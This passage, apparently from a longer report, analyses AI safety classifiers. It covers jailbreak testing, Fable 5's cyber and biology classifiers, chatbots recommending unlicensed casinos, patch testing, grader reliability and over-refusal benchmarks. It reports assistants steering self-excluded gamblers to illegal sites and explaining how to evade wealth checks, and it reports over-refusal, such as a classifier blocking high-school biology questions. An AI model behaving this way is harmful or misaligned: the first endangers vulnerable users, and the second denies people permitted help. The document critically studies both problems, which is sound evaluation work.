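The saving in computing power is large, but the last improvement in security is less certain. At the third design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 1.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, so finding only one could easily be luck. The designs also guarded different Claude models, and the researchers changed the questions and rewards during the series.

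Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final design without finding a universal jailbreak. That is encouraging, but they had not found one for the third design either, and experts working outside the reward programme later did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Whether testing finds a jailbreak therefore depends a lot on who is attacking and what tools they have.

Anthropic describes the final refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%, a figure from 2025. But in the newer comparison, the older design refused only 0.073% of traffic. The new design's rate is about a third lower than that, so most of the improvement came from something else.

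### The new classifier for Fable 5

The Fable 5 jailbreak concerned hacking, an area where Anthropic also relied on classifiers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirms that, in one case, the technique reported by Amazon's researchers produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

While Fable 5 was suspended, Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the reported behaviour. It announced the result on 30 June, 18 days after the government's order. That fits the company's target of days to weeks, though Anthropic had an unusually strong reason to hurry.

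Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases. In a very small share of cases, it says, the model may still give information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. The 99% figure applies only to that technique, not to jailbreaks of Fable 5 in general.

Anthropic gave no matching figure for altered versions of the technique, which would be more useful for judging how well a patch will hold up. In the Rapid Response experiment, familiar attacks kept 0.4% of their original success rate after the patch, while unseen variants kept 6.4%, 16 times as much. Fable 5's classifier may do better or worse than that, and Anthropic's announcement doesn't describe the prompts behind its 99% figure.

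Researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new safeguards, and Anthropic says they agree that the safeguards are "extraordinarily strong". Outside testing is stronger evidence than the company's assurance alone, but Anthropic is relaying the researchers' verdict and doesn't give their results. The praise also covers the old safeguards, so readers can't tell from it how much the new classifier added.

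Blocked requests still fall back to Claude Opus 4.8, with a notice to the user. Opus 4.8 is one of the models that reproduced the Amazon demonstration in Anthropic's tests, so the fallback may not keep that information from an attacker. The arrangement makes more sense as a way to withhold capabilities that only Fable 5 has, which is how Anthropic describes the classifiers' purpose. It also makes false positives less disruptive, since a programmer whose harmless request is blocked still gets an answer from a weaker model.

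Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Users had already complained that the model was too restrictive when it was first released, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*. Anthropic published no figure for the extra blocks, so customers can't weigh them against the 99%.

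### The safety margin

Anthropic blocks some harmless requests on purpose. It trains Fable 5's cyber classifiers to distinguish four kinds of request: prohibited uses, such as creating ransomware; high-risk work that security professionals also do, such as breaking into a system to test it; low-risk work, such as finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find; and benign work, such as debugging and installing security updates. Anthropic wants the classifiers to block the prohibited and high-risk requests.

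A classifier's safety margin consists of the probably harmless requests it is set to block so that fewer harmful ones get through. For Fable 5, the margin includes a large share of low-risk requests and some benign ones. Anthropic illustrates this with a diagram that orders requests from harmless to harmful and marks where blocking begins.

| Row in the diagram | What it shows |
|---|---|
| A: usual margin | The boundary lies a little way inside the harmless range |
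| B: Fable 5's margin | The boundary lies further inside, so the classifier blocks more harmless requests and misses fewer harmful ones |
| C: minor jailbreak | A request gets past the classifier, but what it unlocks is still within the margin |
| D: narrow harmful jailbreak | A request gets past the margin and unlocks one specific harmful behaviour |
| E: universal jailbreak | A technique unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviours |

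A wide margin means the chatbot also refuses some requests that are probably harmless. If a jailbreak shifts the boundary slightly towards the harmful end, the attacker only gets answers to those requests.

Because harmful requests are rare, a wider margin can block many more harmless requests for each additional harmful one it catches. Suppose that a million coding requests include 100 harmful ones. With a narrow margin, the classifier might catch 95 of those and block 0.1% of the rest, or about 1,000 harmless requests. With a wider margin, it might catch 99 and block 1% of the rest, or about 10,000. The wider margin would then stop four more harmful requests and block about 9,000 more harmless ones. That tradeoff is worth making if one of the four would have led to an attack on a hospital, but not for Copilot's activation answer, since many of the blocked users would be paying customers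 and the harm prevented would be small.

Anthropic puts the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by 30 June in row C. Most of what the Amazon researchers obtained fits there, but the exploit code is harder to place, because exploit development belongs to the high-risk category. Anthropic says a minor jailbreak can sometimes reach ambiguous requests beyond the margin, but if so, "minor" no longer means that the unlocked behaviour was almost certainly harmless.

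Anthropic can move the boundary again as its classifiers get better at telling the two kinds of request apart. It later revised Fable 5's biology classifier, which Anthropic says now blocks far fewer harmless requests than at launch. It has also promised to keep reducing false positives for coding, but has set no target.

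## Unlicensed casinos: when the right answer depends on the country

Copilot's activation script bypassed the Windows licence regardless of the user's country. Casino recommendations are harder to judge, because a casino licensed in one country may be operating illegally in another. A company therefore can't fix bad gambling recommendations by using the same list of banned casinos everywhere.

### Seven assistants in ten countries

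In March 2026, the cross-border journalism group Investigate Europe published *AI chatbots lure vulnerable gamblers to unlicensed betting websites* (Peigné and Portocarrero, 2026). Over two weeks, reporters in ten European countries asked ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Mistral's Le Chat about online gambling, using each country's language. Three quarters of the replies recommended gambling sites "not licensed in Europe". Regulators had already blacklisted or fined dozens of these sites for lacking a domestic licence.

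That figure covers different kinds of questions. Some prompts asked for the biggest bonuses, while others asked for sites that don't require proof of age, which makes an unlicensed site a likely answer. But ordinary questions also produced bad recommendations, as one did in the Copilot activation case. When asked in Greece for casinos with good bonuses and fast payouts, ChatGPT recommended ten, all on the Greek regulator's blacklist. Copilot recommended unlicensed casinos in Austria.

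Claude was the assistant most likely to avoid naming unlicensed operators. AlienWP's *AI chatbots recommending unlicensed online casinos, European investigation finds* reports that, among three of the others, Meta AI recommended unlicensed casinos in 27 of 30 prompts, Gemini in 26 and ChatGPT in 22. Investigate Europe's article doesn't include those counts, so they are less reliable than the overall figure. The article also doesn't report how often Claude named a licensed casino instead, and an assistant that refused every gambling question would have done equally well on this measure.

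### Requests to avoid self-exclusion

A self-exclusion scheme lets people ban themselves from gambling. In the Netherlands, someone who joins the register, called Cruks or Gokstop, stays on it for at least six months. Licensed operators must check the register before letting anyone play, according to the Kansspelautoriteit, the Dutch gambling regulator. GamStop in the UK and Oasis in Germany are similar schemes. Unlicensed casinos are outside these schemes, so a person who has tried to stop can still gamble there.

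All seven assistants recommended sites outside GamStop when Investigate Europe's reporters asked for them. Grok, Meta AI and Gemini recommended unlicensed operators in all ten countries when asked for sites that avoid self-exclusion or identity checks. In Germany, Gemini's output included the claim that offshore casinos outside Oasis "offer more freedom".

The Guardian, working with Investigate Europe, published the UK results on 8 March as *AI chatbots point vulnerable social media users to illegal online casinos, analysis shows*, which is listed in Investigate Europe's *Shady bets*. The UK investigation put six prompts to Copilot, Grok, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Gemini, according to eWeek's *AI Chatbots Point Users to Illegal Gambling Sites, Investigation Finds* (2026). All five recommended illegal operators. Meta AI and Gemini also gave tips on avoiding "source of wealth" checks, which are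 meant to catch illegal activity and people gambling more than they can afford, according to *AI chatbots point vulnerable users to illegal online gambling* (2026) by the campaign group CARE.

Only Copilot and ChatGPT began any of their answers with a health warning, and only two of the five assistants told users where to get help with a gambling problem. The warnings didn't stop the recommendations. ChatGPT listed illicit sites and offered to compare their bonuses and payout speeds, according to The News' *AI chatbots direct social media users to illegal online activities, analysis finds*.

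### The companies' replies

An OpenAI spokesperson told Investigate Europe that the company trains ChatGPT to refuse requests that facilitate illicit behaviour, and added, "In this case, it did so, instead providing factual information and lawful alternatives." This statement is hard to reconcile with the reported answers, especially the list of ten blacklisted casinos in Greece. OpenAI may have been describing a different reply, or it may count a list of casinos with a warning as factual information. Reading the complete conversations would settle which explanation is right.

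Microsoft said that Copilot draws on information from websites and encourages users to review the sources. It said Copilot's protections against unlawful recommendations include automated safety systems, detection of problem prompts and human review. Asking users to review sources is weak protection here, because a promotional page can describe an unlicensed casino as trustworthy. In the UK test, Copilot itself called illegal casinos "reputable" or "trusted".

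Google didn't answer Investigate Europe, but The News relays a company statement that Gemini should give helpful information and highlight risks where appropriate, and that Google was constantly refining its safeguards. Meta and X didn't respond to either outlet, and Anthropic and Mistral didn't respond to Investigate Europe.

Gemini was the only assistant in the UK test to offer a step-by-step guide to reaching unlicensed casinos. In a second test, it refused. Google may have patched it between the tests, but a single refusal could also be due to chance.

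### The Dutch test

In a Dutch test published at the end of September 2026, all ten assistants named at least one casino without a Dutch licence, and three listed unlicensed casinos as legal (Tupikova, 2026, *Dutch Study Finds All 10 AI Assistants Named Unlicensed Casinos*). The second finding is more serious, because a user who asks for a legal casino and gets an illegal one has tried to follow the rules and has no reason to look further.

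XY Legal Solutions ran the test in August and September, according to Evans's *New study finds AI assistants wrongly label unlicensed casinos as KSA-approved* (2026). The KVA, a quality mark for gambling affiliates (websites that promote casinos and send them customers), published the study. KVA members follow a code that commits them to promoting licensed operators, according to SBC News' *Dutch affiliates stand on quality as KVA unveils new website* (2025). XY Legal Solutions founded the KVA and sells a similar mark in six other countries for €695 a year, according to iGB Affiliate's *KVA founders launch affiliate quality mark for six markets*.

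Both organisations therefore have something to gain. The KVA's members compete with websites that promote unlicensed casinos, and probably with AI assistants too, since a user who gets a recommendation from ChatGPT needs an affiliate's page less. Anyone can check a casino's name against the regulator's public list, so the findings shouldn't be dismissed because of this interest. The choice of questions is a better reason for caution. *Onderzoek KVA* (Noeken, 2026) reports that one series was openly leading, asking about casinos outside Cruks and then pressing for names. Even the series labelled neutral included a question about international sites, which invites chatbots to name unlicensed casinos.

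The Dutch test did not repeat the earlier one, so the two investigations don't show whether assistants got worse between March and September.

| | Investigate Europe, March | KVA, August–September |
|---|---|---|
| Assistants | Seven | The same seven, plus Google AI Mode, Perplexity and DeepSeek |
| Countries | Ten | The Netherlands |
| Questions | A range of prompts, some about avoiding checks | Three series of three, some neutral and some leading |
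| Main figure | Share of replies that recommended unlicensed sites | Number of assistants that named at least one unlicensed site |

The last row makes the biggest difference. Suppose a company cut the share of replies naming an unlicensed casino from three quarters to one quarter. If the replies were independent, the chance that at least one of nine would name such a casino would still be 1 − 0.75⁹, or about 92%. The replies in the Dutch test weren't independent, because some questions followed up on earlier ones, but an assistant could still improve a lot and fail. Claude did best in March and then named an unlicensed casino in the Dutch test, but that doesn't mean it had got worse.

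### Promotional pages and fraudulent shops

The web contains a lot of advertising for unlicensed casinos, which assistants can learn from in training or find when they search. Paulo Dimas, who heads the Center for Responsible AI in Portugal, told Investigate Europe that illegal operators publish huge numbers of promotional pages to rank highly in search results, and that models learn the industry's marketing language from them. This would explain why several assistants praised "freedom" and fast payouts as an advertisement would. But this is one expert's explanation, and the tests didn't separate what the models had learned from what they found by searching.

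Search results alone could lead a chatbot to recommend illegal casinos. In May 2026, the KVA counted 41 websites aimed at Dutch people who want to gamble outside Cruks, with an estimated 1.68 million visits a month from the Netherlands, according to Blik op Nieuws' *Illegale 'Casino zonder Cruks'-websites trekken 1,6 miljoen Nederlandse bezoekers per maand*. Blik op Nieuws' *Onderzoek* reports that in a later KVA study of Google and Bing, seven or eight of the first ten results for some searches about avoiding Cruks promoted illegal casinos. Searches for how to end self-exclusion also returned such pages. The workplace version of Copilot uses Bing for its searches.

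Paid advertising is more tightly controlled. In January 2026, the Dutch consumers' association found no illegal casinos advertising through Google, although it did find some on Meta's platforms, according to Consumentenbond's *Jongeren zijn het mikpunt van veel gokreclame*. ChatGPT's advertising service reached the Netherlands in late August but doesn't allow gambling advertisements, according to Noeken (2026) in *Voorlopig geen gokreclames in ChatGPT*. Unlicensed casinos may therefore appear in ChatGPT's answers without paying, even though licensed casinos can't buy advertisements there.

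Online shopping has the same problem with sources. In a study from November 2026, the company Podqi asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity where to buy about 151 brands, whether the brands shipped abroad and what their regional websites were. Landymore (2026) reports in *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* that risky sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. These sites impersonated real retailers, used the names of defunct ones or sold counterfeits.

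Of the answers that showed a risky site, 57% recommended it, 34% mentioned it without comment and only 9% warned the shopper against it. Smaller brands were more likely to lose out to a fraudulent site, perhaps because less genuine material about them exists. An independent repeat would be useful, particularly to check which sites Podqi classed as risky, because Podqi is a business and its chief executive promoted the findings in the press.

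The percentages are much lower than the three quarters in Investigate Europe's test, but the questions differ too much for a comparison. A shopper asking about a known brand can usually be sent to a genuine shop, but there is no licensed casino to recommend to someone who wants one that ignores self-exclusion. The fixes also differ, because a company can exclude a counterfeit shop from its search results everywhere, while a casino it excludes in one country may be a good answer in another.

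### Why blanket refusal fits badly

The simplest fix would be to refuse all requests to recommend a casino. This would help some people with gambling problems and only slightly inconvenience users who want a legal casino. It is probably the right policy for an assistant that can't tell where its users are.

As a general rule, though, refusing to recommend any casino treats legal and illegal gambling alike. The Consumentenbond counted 29 online casinos with a Dutch licence in early 2026. The biggest advertiser among them on Facebook and Instagram was TOTO Casino, which is state-owned. A blanket refusal would stop an assistant from naming even TOTO, and some of the people it turned away would use a search engine instead, where they might find the promotional pages.

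A rule that accepted any European licence would be too lenient. The Dutch ban covers every operator without a Dutch licence, even one licensed in another EU country, according to Chambers' *Gaming Law 2024* (2024). A chatbot's recommendation of the same casino can therefore be lawful in the country that licensed it but unlawful in the Netherlands. If "not licensed in Europe" in Investigate Europe's main figure means that a site had no European licence at all, the figure leaves out sites that were licensed in Europe but not in the user's country.

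### Working through a fix

If a user asks in Dutch for a good online casino, the assistant first has to work out which country's rules apply. It could use the country on the account, the location of the internet connection or something the user has said. Language is a poor guide, because many Belgians speak Dutch and Belgium has its own gambling regulator. A traveller's connection may point to a different country from the account, and a user can hide their location with a VPN. A business that uses the model through an API may not pass on the user's location. When the signals conflict, the assistant can ask, and it should not name a casino until it knows which country's rules apply.

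Next, the assistant checks the regulator's register. Choosing from the list of licensed casinos would be safer than searching the web and removing the illegal ones. The Dutch list has only 29 names, which is short enough for ordinary software to search. This approach would directly address the mistake made by the three assistants that presented unlicensed casinos as legal.

The register check can still go wrong. A stored copy of the list goes out of date when a casino gains or loses its licence. The Dutch government is considering a limit on the number of licences, according to a letter to parliament (Tweede Kamer, 2026). The software also needs to match the exact web address, since an unlicensed site can copy a licensed casino's name. If the register is unavailable, the assistant can link to the regulator's website without naming any casinos.

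Even when given the right list, the model might add a casino from its training data. A second check could compare every casino named in the finished reply with the register. But that check would also flag harmless mentions, such as a news summary about a casino that the regulator had fined. The software therefore has to distinguish recommending a casino from mentioning one, which requires a judgement about meaning and brings back some of the uncertainty that the register removed.

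The company can also filter its sources, for instance by removing from its search results the 41 promotional sites that the KVA counted. Otherwise, an answer that names no illegal casino can still link to a page full of them. The sites' owners can move to new addresses, so the company would have to keep the list up to date. It would also have to choose sites individually, because licensed operators and legal affiliates publish warning pages aimed at the same searches, and a keyword filter would remove those too.

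A request to get around self-exclusion needs different treatment. In the Netherlands, licensed casinos have to check the self-exclusion register, so none of them can meet such a request. The assistant should therefore name no casinos, and it doesn't need to know whether the user is on the register. If a self-excluded person only asks for a good casino, listing licensed ones does limited harm, since those casinos should turn the person away.

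These requests are hard to recognise. A user may ask for a casino with no identity checks and never mention self-exclusion, or may say the question is only for information. If the assistant is too suspicious, it will refuse a worried parent who wants to know how these sites work, or someone who wants to end a self-exclusion through the official process. The assistant can fully explain the scheme and its rules to such users without naming any unlicensed casinos, so it doesn't need to know their motives.

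Finally, the assistant should offer help, such as a gambling helpline in the user's country and a link to the self-exclusion register. This goes wrong if the assistant mistakes the country and sends a Dutch user to a British service, or if the contact details are out of date. Help also does little good above a list of illegal casinos, as the answers with health warnings showed in March. If someone is trying to get around self-exclusion, the assistant should offer help instead of the list.

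Together, these steps would probably prevent most of the reported failures. The register check is the most valuable because it replaces the model's judgement with an official record, but it depends on identifying the user's country correctly. With the wrong country, the assistant would recommend a casino that is illegal for the user and reassure them that it is licensed.

### What regulators have done

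Dutch law gives the regulator a fairly direct power to act, because the Gambling Act prohibits promoting unlicensed gambling as well as offering it, according to Law & More's *Dutch Gambling Act*. On 9 March 2026, the day Investigate Europe published its findings, the Kansspelautoriteit (2026) issued a sanction decision in a case concerning Nedergaming under the ban on promotion in Article 1(1)(b). The case involved advertising for unlicensed online gambling, not an AI company. An assistant that recommends an illegal casino arguably promotes it too, but its maker could reply that the recommendation was unpaid and unintended.

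The Dutch regulator is also acting against the sources. In its plan for 2026, the Kansspelautoriteit (2026) says it has already had several affiliate sites with .nl addresses made unreachable and will extend this work with payment companies, social media companies and web hosts. Removing a promotional site could improve the answers of every assistant that searches the web without their makers changing anything, but affiliates can register addresses outside .nl.

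The UK's main law is the Online Safety Act, which requires online services to deal with illegal content. In February 2026, before the casino tests came out, the government announced that it would "shut a legal loophole" and apply those duties to all AI chatbot providers, according to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026), so the Act may not yet have covered every assistant in the tests. After the tests, a government spokesperson said that chatbots "must protect all users from illegal content" and that ministers would go further if the evidence justified it. The Gambling Commission said it took the issue seriously and was part of a government task force that wants technology companies to take more responsibility for harmful content.

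The European Commission told Investigate Europe that it was monitoring how the systems interact with users and would assess whether to follow up, but declined to comment on enforcement. Tiemo Wölken, a member of the European Parliament who helped shape the Digital Services Act, argued that the EU could better use that law and the AI Act to make companies deal with the risks. The UK and EU responses to the March tests were statements of concern or intent, and none imposed a penalty.

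## Testing a fix before and after release

In the UK casino test, Gemini gave reporters a guide to reaching unlicensed casinos and later refused, but one refusal couldn't show whether Google had fixed anything. Google could have found out by asking the old and new versions the same question hundreds of times. A company testing a fix needs to know how often the bad answer still appears and how many good answers the fix blocks.

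### The test plan

The tester copies the reported conversation exactly and runs it several times on both the old version and the patched one. If the old version no longer gives the bad answer, something else has changed, perhaps the search results, so a good answer from the patched version doesn't show that the patch works.

The next step is to test reworded questions, since people asking Copilot about activation might misspell words, use slang or just describe the message on their screen. The test questions should differ from the ones the developers used to build the fix. Peng and colleagues used different harmful requests to train and test their patches against jailbreaks, so a classifier couldn't do well just by memorizing the requests.

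The tester then repeats the questions in other languages, because safety training can carry over poorly. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) includes results for Meta's Llama-3-8B on 315 prompts from a jailbreak test in each of ten languages. GPT-4o judged 9 of the model's answers unsafe in English, 52 in Italian and 129 in Swahili. Llama-3-8B is a small model from 2024 and newer models may do better, but a company that tests only in English could miss most of a chatbot's unsafe answers.

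The answer may also depend on what comes earlier in the conversation, so the tester asks again after several harmless messages. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) found that asking a single neutral question first made all nine models tested less likely to answer opinion questions about institutions, by about 18 percentage points on average. The neutral question didn't have that effect on questions from public benchmarks, so the tester can't assume that earlier messages always affect answers in the same way. Anthropic tests single messages and longer conversations separately. In the longer conversations, Claude Opus 5 behaved much like Opus 4.8, but some of its replies about making risky activities safer were longer and more detailed than Anthropic wanted.

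The tester then tries related topics. For the activation fix, these include Microsoft Office and other companies' paid software. If Copilot refuses to provide an activation script for Windows but provides one for Office, the fix probably depends on the product's name.

Harmless look-alikes are requests that resemble the prohibited one but should be answered. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", which is about stopping a computer program. For Copilot, the tester could write as a customer whose valid key stopped working after a repair, or as an administrator setting up office computers. Some of these test users should explain why they are asking, because giving a legitimate reason can increase refusals. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) found that this could happen when a request was presented as coming from a legal authority.

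The last step is to run the whole regression test, which should include past failures and harmless requests that earlier patches blocked by mistake. A newer model can bring back an old problem. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) measured how often models refused harmless tasks when told to adopt a persona. Refusals fell in newer Llama and Qwen models but rose in Google's Gemma 2, whose medium-sized version refused 13% of the time in one task that involved judging offensive text.

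Because a chatbot's answers vary from run to run, the regression test can't require zero failures. If the set holds 1,000 old faults and each still appears 1% of the time, a run will produce ten failures on average. Forty failures would suggest that the latest change had broken something.

### How many tries are enough

Suppose a patched assistant still gives the bad answer 1% of the time. A tester who tries it 20 times has about an 82% chance (0.99²⁰) of seeing no failures and might wrongly conclude that the fault is gone.

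A clean result is much more informative with 300 tries. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of no failures in 300 independent tries would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so a clean result puts the rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. Dividing three by the number of clean tries gives this upper limit approximately, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean tries. If one of the 300 tries fails, the upper limit rises to about 1.6%.

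Repeated tries of the same question aren't always independent. In Jordan's main experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol gave word-for-word identical final answers in 23% of the pairs of runs that repeated the same test. Asking such a model the same question 300 times provides much less information than the calculation assumes.

Adding questions is usually better than adding repetitions. For one of Jordan's measurements on Opus 5, asking 60 questions ten times each instead of once narrowed the margin of error from 12.9 to 8.6 percentage points. Increasing the number of questions from 10 to 60, with ten repetitions of each, narrowed it from 19.4 to 8.7. For the activation fix, asking 100 different wordings three times each would be a better test than asking one wording 300 times.

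The 1% limit also applies only to people who ask in roughly the same ways as the tester. That makes it useful for failures on ordinary questions, where the company can sample how customers normally write. But attackers choose their wording deliberately. If three of 300 jailbreak prompts succeed, the average failure rate is 1%, but an attacker who finds one of those three can keep using it.

### Grading thousands of answers

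People can't read every answer in a test this large, so companies and researchers use automated graders. The simplest ones look for phrases such as "I can't help with that". Jordan compared this method with two AI graders that read the whole reply. Phrase matching put GPT-5 mini's refusal rate at 32.8%, against 20.9% from the AI graders, because the model often opened with a refusal phrase and then answered. For Opus 5, phrase matching gave 7.0% and the AI graders 11.5%, because that model's refusals were more conversational. Each language also needs its own phrase list. The original refusal detector for OR-Bench, a widely used benchmark, works only in English, so *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* had to build French and German lists from what models wrote.

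AI graders make different mistakes. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four of them with human judgements of 596 answers to harmful requests. One was a classifier trained for the job, and the others were small general models that followed written grading instructions. The last column below, calculated from Gao's figures, gives the attack success rate based on each grader's labels. The rate based on the human labels was about 45%.

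| Grader | Flagged answers that were harmful | Harmful answers that it flagged | Attack success rate it would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.0% | 64.8% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0% | 17.4% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88.9% | 5.9% | 3% |

A company that used the last grader to test a patch could find almost no failures even if the patch did nothing. Gao didn't tune the grading instructions, so better wording might have helped the three general models. But a company can't know how well its own grader works until people check it.

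A grader can miss harmful answers and still have high overall agreement with a reference grader. Bin Safi (2026), in *The Missing Compliance Class*, had eight graders sort the same 900 answers into refusals, evasions, harmful compliance and gibberish. The share they marked as compliance ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%. On a second set of 900 answers, Llama-3.1-8B marked none as compliance but still agreed with the reference grader 78% of the time, because most of the answers were refusals. It labelled most of the harmful answers as evasions, probably because many were presented as fiction or history. Bin Safi recommends publishing the number of answers under each label, which would make it obvious when a grader has marked none as compliance.

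The grading rules can change the result as much as the grader. In Bin Safi's data, some replies explained how to protect card details when the user had asked how to steal them. Several decisions made after the first grading, including whether to count these replies as refusals or evasions, together raised the share of answers not counted as refusals from 42.3% to 58.7%, while the share of harmful answers hardly changed. A company should decide how to grade such cases before the test. For Copilot, a reply fails if it includes the script, even with a malware warning, and passes if it withholds the script but explains how to recover a lost key.

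Automated grading is more reliable for refusals than for harm. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) found that two AI graders gave stable results on unnecessary refusals but differed substantially on harmful answers. In Jordan's study, a person graded 100 difficult replies without seeing the AI graders' verdicts. Where the two AI graders agreed, they matched the person in 81 of 89 cases, and in seven of the eight errors they counted an answer as a refusal or partial refusal. Human reviewers should therefore check a sample of the answers the grader marked safe, because any harmful answers it missed will not be among the flagged ones.

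### Measuring over-refusal

Over-refusal is an assistant's tendency to decline requests it should answer. Researchers measure it with sets of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. XSTest has 250 hand-written prompts, and OR-Bench has about 80,000 in ten categories. In August 2026, Jordan tested six current models on these and other sets. The table gives the percentage of prompts each model refused, counting only refusals that both AI graders agreed on. OR-Bench-Hard is a harder subset of OR-Bench, and FalseReject is a newer set.

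| Model | XSTest | OR-Bench-Hard | FalseReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4 | 6.2 | 15.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6 | 32.8 | 45.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8 | 9.9 | 26.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8 | 25.9 | 36.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4 | 19.3 | 27.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4 | 7.0 | 15.2 |
| Claude Opus 5, including classifier blocks | 1.6 | 23.6 | 28.7 |

XSTest is now too easy to compare these models well, since a 0.4% refusal rate on its 250 prompts is a single refusal. The harder sets still separate the models, but their prompts were chosen to provoke refusals, so the table doesn't show that Haiku 4.5 refuses nearly half of ordinary requests. Some of the refusals may also be defensible, because the sets' creators decided what counted as harmless.

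On OR-Bench-Hard, Opus 5 itself refused a smaller share of prompts than the other five models. But a classifier blocked another 17.4% of the prompts, and with those included, Opus 5 had the third-highest refusal rate. Anthropic's July assessment of Opus 5 describes its over-refusal rates as among the lowest of any recent model. That is consistent with the model's own refusals in Jordan's test, but users also encounter the classifier.

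Developers' own figures are far lower because their test requests are easier. In 2025, Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* reported that Opus 4.1 refused 0.08% of harmless requests (±0.09 percentage points) and Opus 4 refused 0.05% (±0.07). Those margins are too wide to tell which model refused less. Later that year, *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety* reported that Opus 4.5 refused 0.23% and Sonnet 4.5 refused 0.05%. The refusals were mostly about chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking, so researchers in those fields would have been refused much more often than the average suggests.

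A model that refuses many requests can still be unsafe. Al Hasan and Biswas tested 21 open models, mostly small and from earlier generations, and found almost no correlation between refusing harmless requests and giving harmful answers. On OR-Bench, Airavata, an Indian model, refused 40.7% of the harmless prompts and still gave unsafe answers to 11.7% of the toxic ones. Qwen-2.5-7B refused 0.8% of the harmless prompts and gave unsafe answers to 0.16% of the toxic ones. A fix that increases refusals may therefore make the assistant less useful without making it safer, so the company has to measure both how often it refuses harmless requests and how often it gives harmful answers.

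### Why most blocks can be mistakes

Because misuse is rare, a classifier that does well in tests can still be wrong most of the times it blocks a request. For example, if 0.1% of 10 million requests are misuse, a classifier that catches 99% of misuse and wrongly blocks 1% of everything else would block 9,900 misuse requests and 99,900 legitimate ones.

| | Requests | Blocked | Let through |
|---|---|---|---|
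| Misuse | 10,000 | 9,900 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,990,000 | 99,900 | 9,890,100 |
| Total | 10,000,000 | 109,800 | 9,890,200 |

The classifier blocks 9,900 harmful requests and 99,900 harmless ones, so about 91% of its blocks are mistakes, even though it blocks only 1% of harmless requests. The company's engineers may be looking at the 1% figure, while nearly everyone who complains about a block had a harmless request blocked.

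A test set can understate the share of blocks that are mistakes. If the company tests the same classifier on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests, it will block about 990 of the harmful requests and 10 of the harmless ones, so only 1% of the blocks will be mistakes. To estimate the share after release, the company has to apply the two error rates to its real mix of harmful and harmless requests.

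Catching more misuse would hardly help here, since the classifier already misses only 100 harmful requests. Lowering the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.1% would help much more. The classifier would then wrongly block 9,990 requests, and about half its blocks would be correct.

Whether it is acceptable for 91% of blocks to be mistakes depends on how much harm the correct blocks prevent, as does the width of the safety margin.

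### Fable 5's biology classifier

Anthropic says it chose to release Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked because it judged that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. It accepted a very high rate of mistakes from the classifier that blocked these requests, rather than delay the model's general release by weeks or months until the classifier was more precise.

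An outside test from around the launch gives an idea of how often the classifier blocked harmless questions. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* tested the model on 120 multiple-choice exam questions, 15 from each of eight subjects, and the classifier blocked 43. It blocked all 15 high-school biology questions, including one about natural selection in giraffes, but only 11 of the 15 on virology. It blocked none in mathematics, philosophy, econometrics or computer security. The older Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions.

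This is a small test by an unknown author, but 15 blocks out of 15 is still strong evidence. If the classifier blocked 80% of such questions, it would block all 15 less than 4% of the time. The test's write-up calls the biology results a misfire, but by Anthropic's account, they were closer to what the company intended.

Neither of Anthropic's early overall measures would have revealed the problem. Tech Jack Solutions reports that fallback happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but that average includes sessions from users who never asked about biology. Anthropic also reported that the model itself very rarely refused acceptable requests in tests of usage policy, user wellbeing and bias, but those tests didn't cover the biology classifier in front of the model.

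Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe the harmless uses in more detail. It asked experts inside and outside the company to comment, generated new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. It then checked that the new version still generally blocked harmful requests and dual-use research, which could serve either medicine or weapons.

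On 7 August 2026, Anthropic announced that the update had cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests across products. Users should now get answers from Fable 5 about lab results, symptoms and biology coursework. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5, so Anthropic says Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

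That is probably a large improvement for students and patients, but the 85% figure doesn't measure the most important safety result, which is how much misuse the new classifier catches. In the earlier illustration, an 85% cut in the 109,800 blocks would leave 16,470. Those could include all 9,900 of the harmful requests the classifier used to catch, along with 6,570 harmless ones, or they could include none of the harmful requests. Anthropic says the classifier still "generally" blocks dangerous requests, which makes the second case very unlikely, but it gives no catch rate.

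The figure also counts fallbacks, not mistakes, so false positives may not have fallen by exactly 85%. Anthropic published no absolute numbers, so a biology student can't tell whether the remaining 15% is one question a month or one a day. The announcement says that classifiers must withstand jailbreaks but doesn't report how well the new one does. Repeating the 120 exam questions would be an easy independent check on false positives, but measuring false negatives would take expert red-teamers and Anthropic's cooperation.

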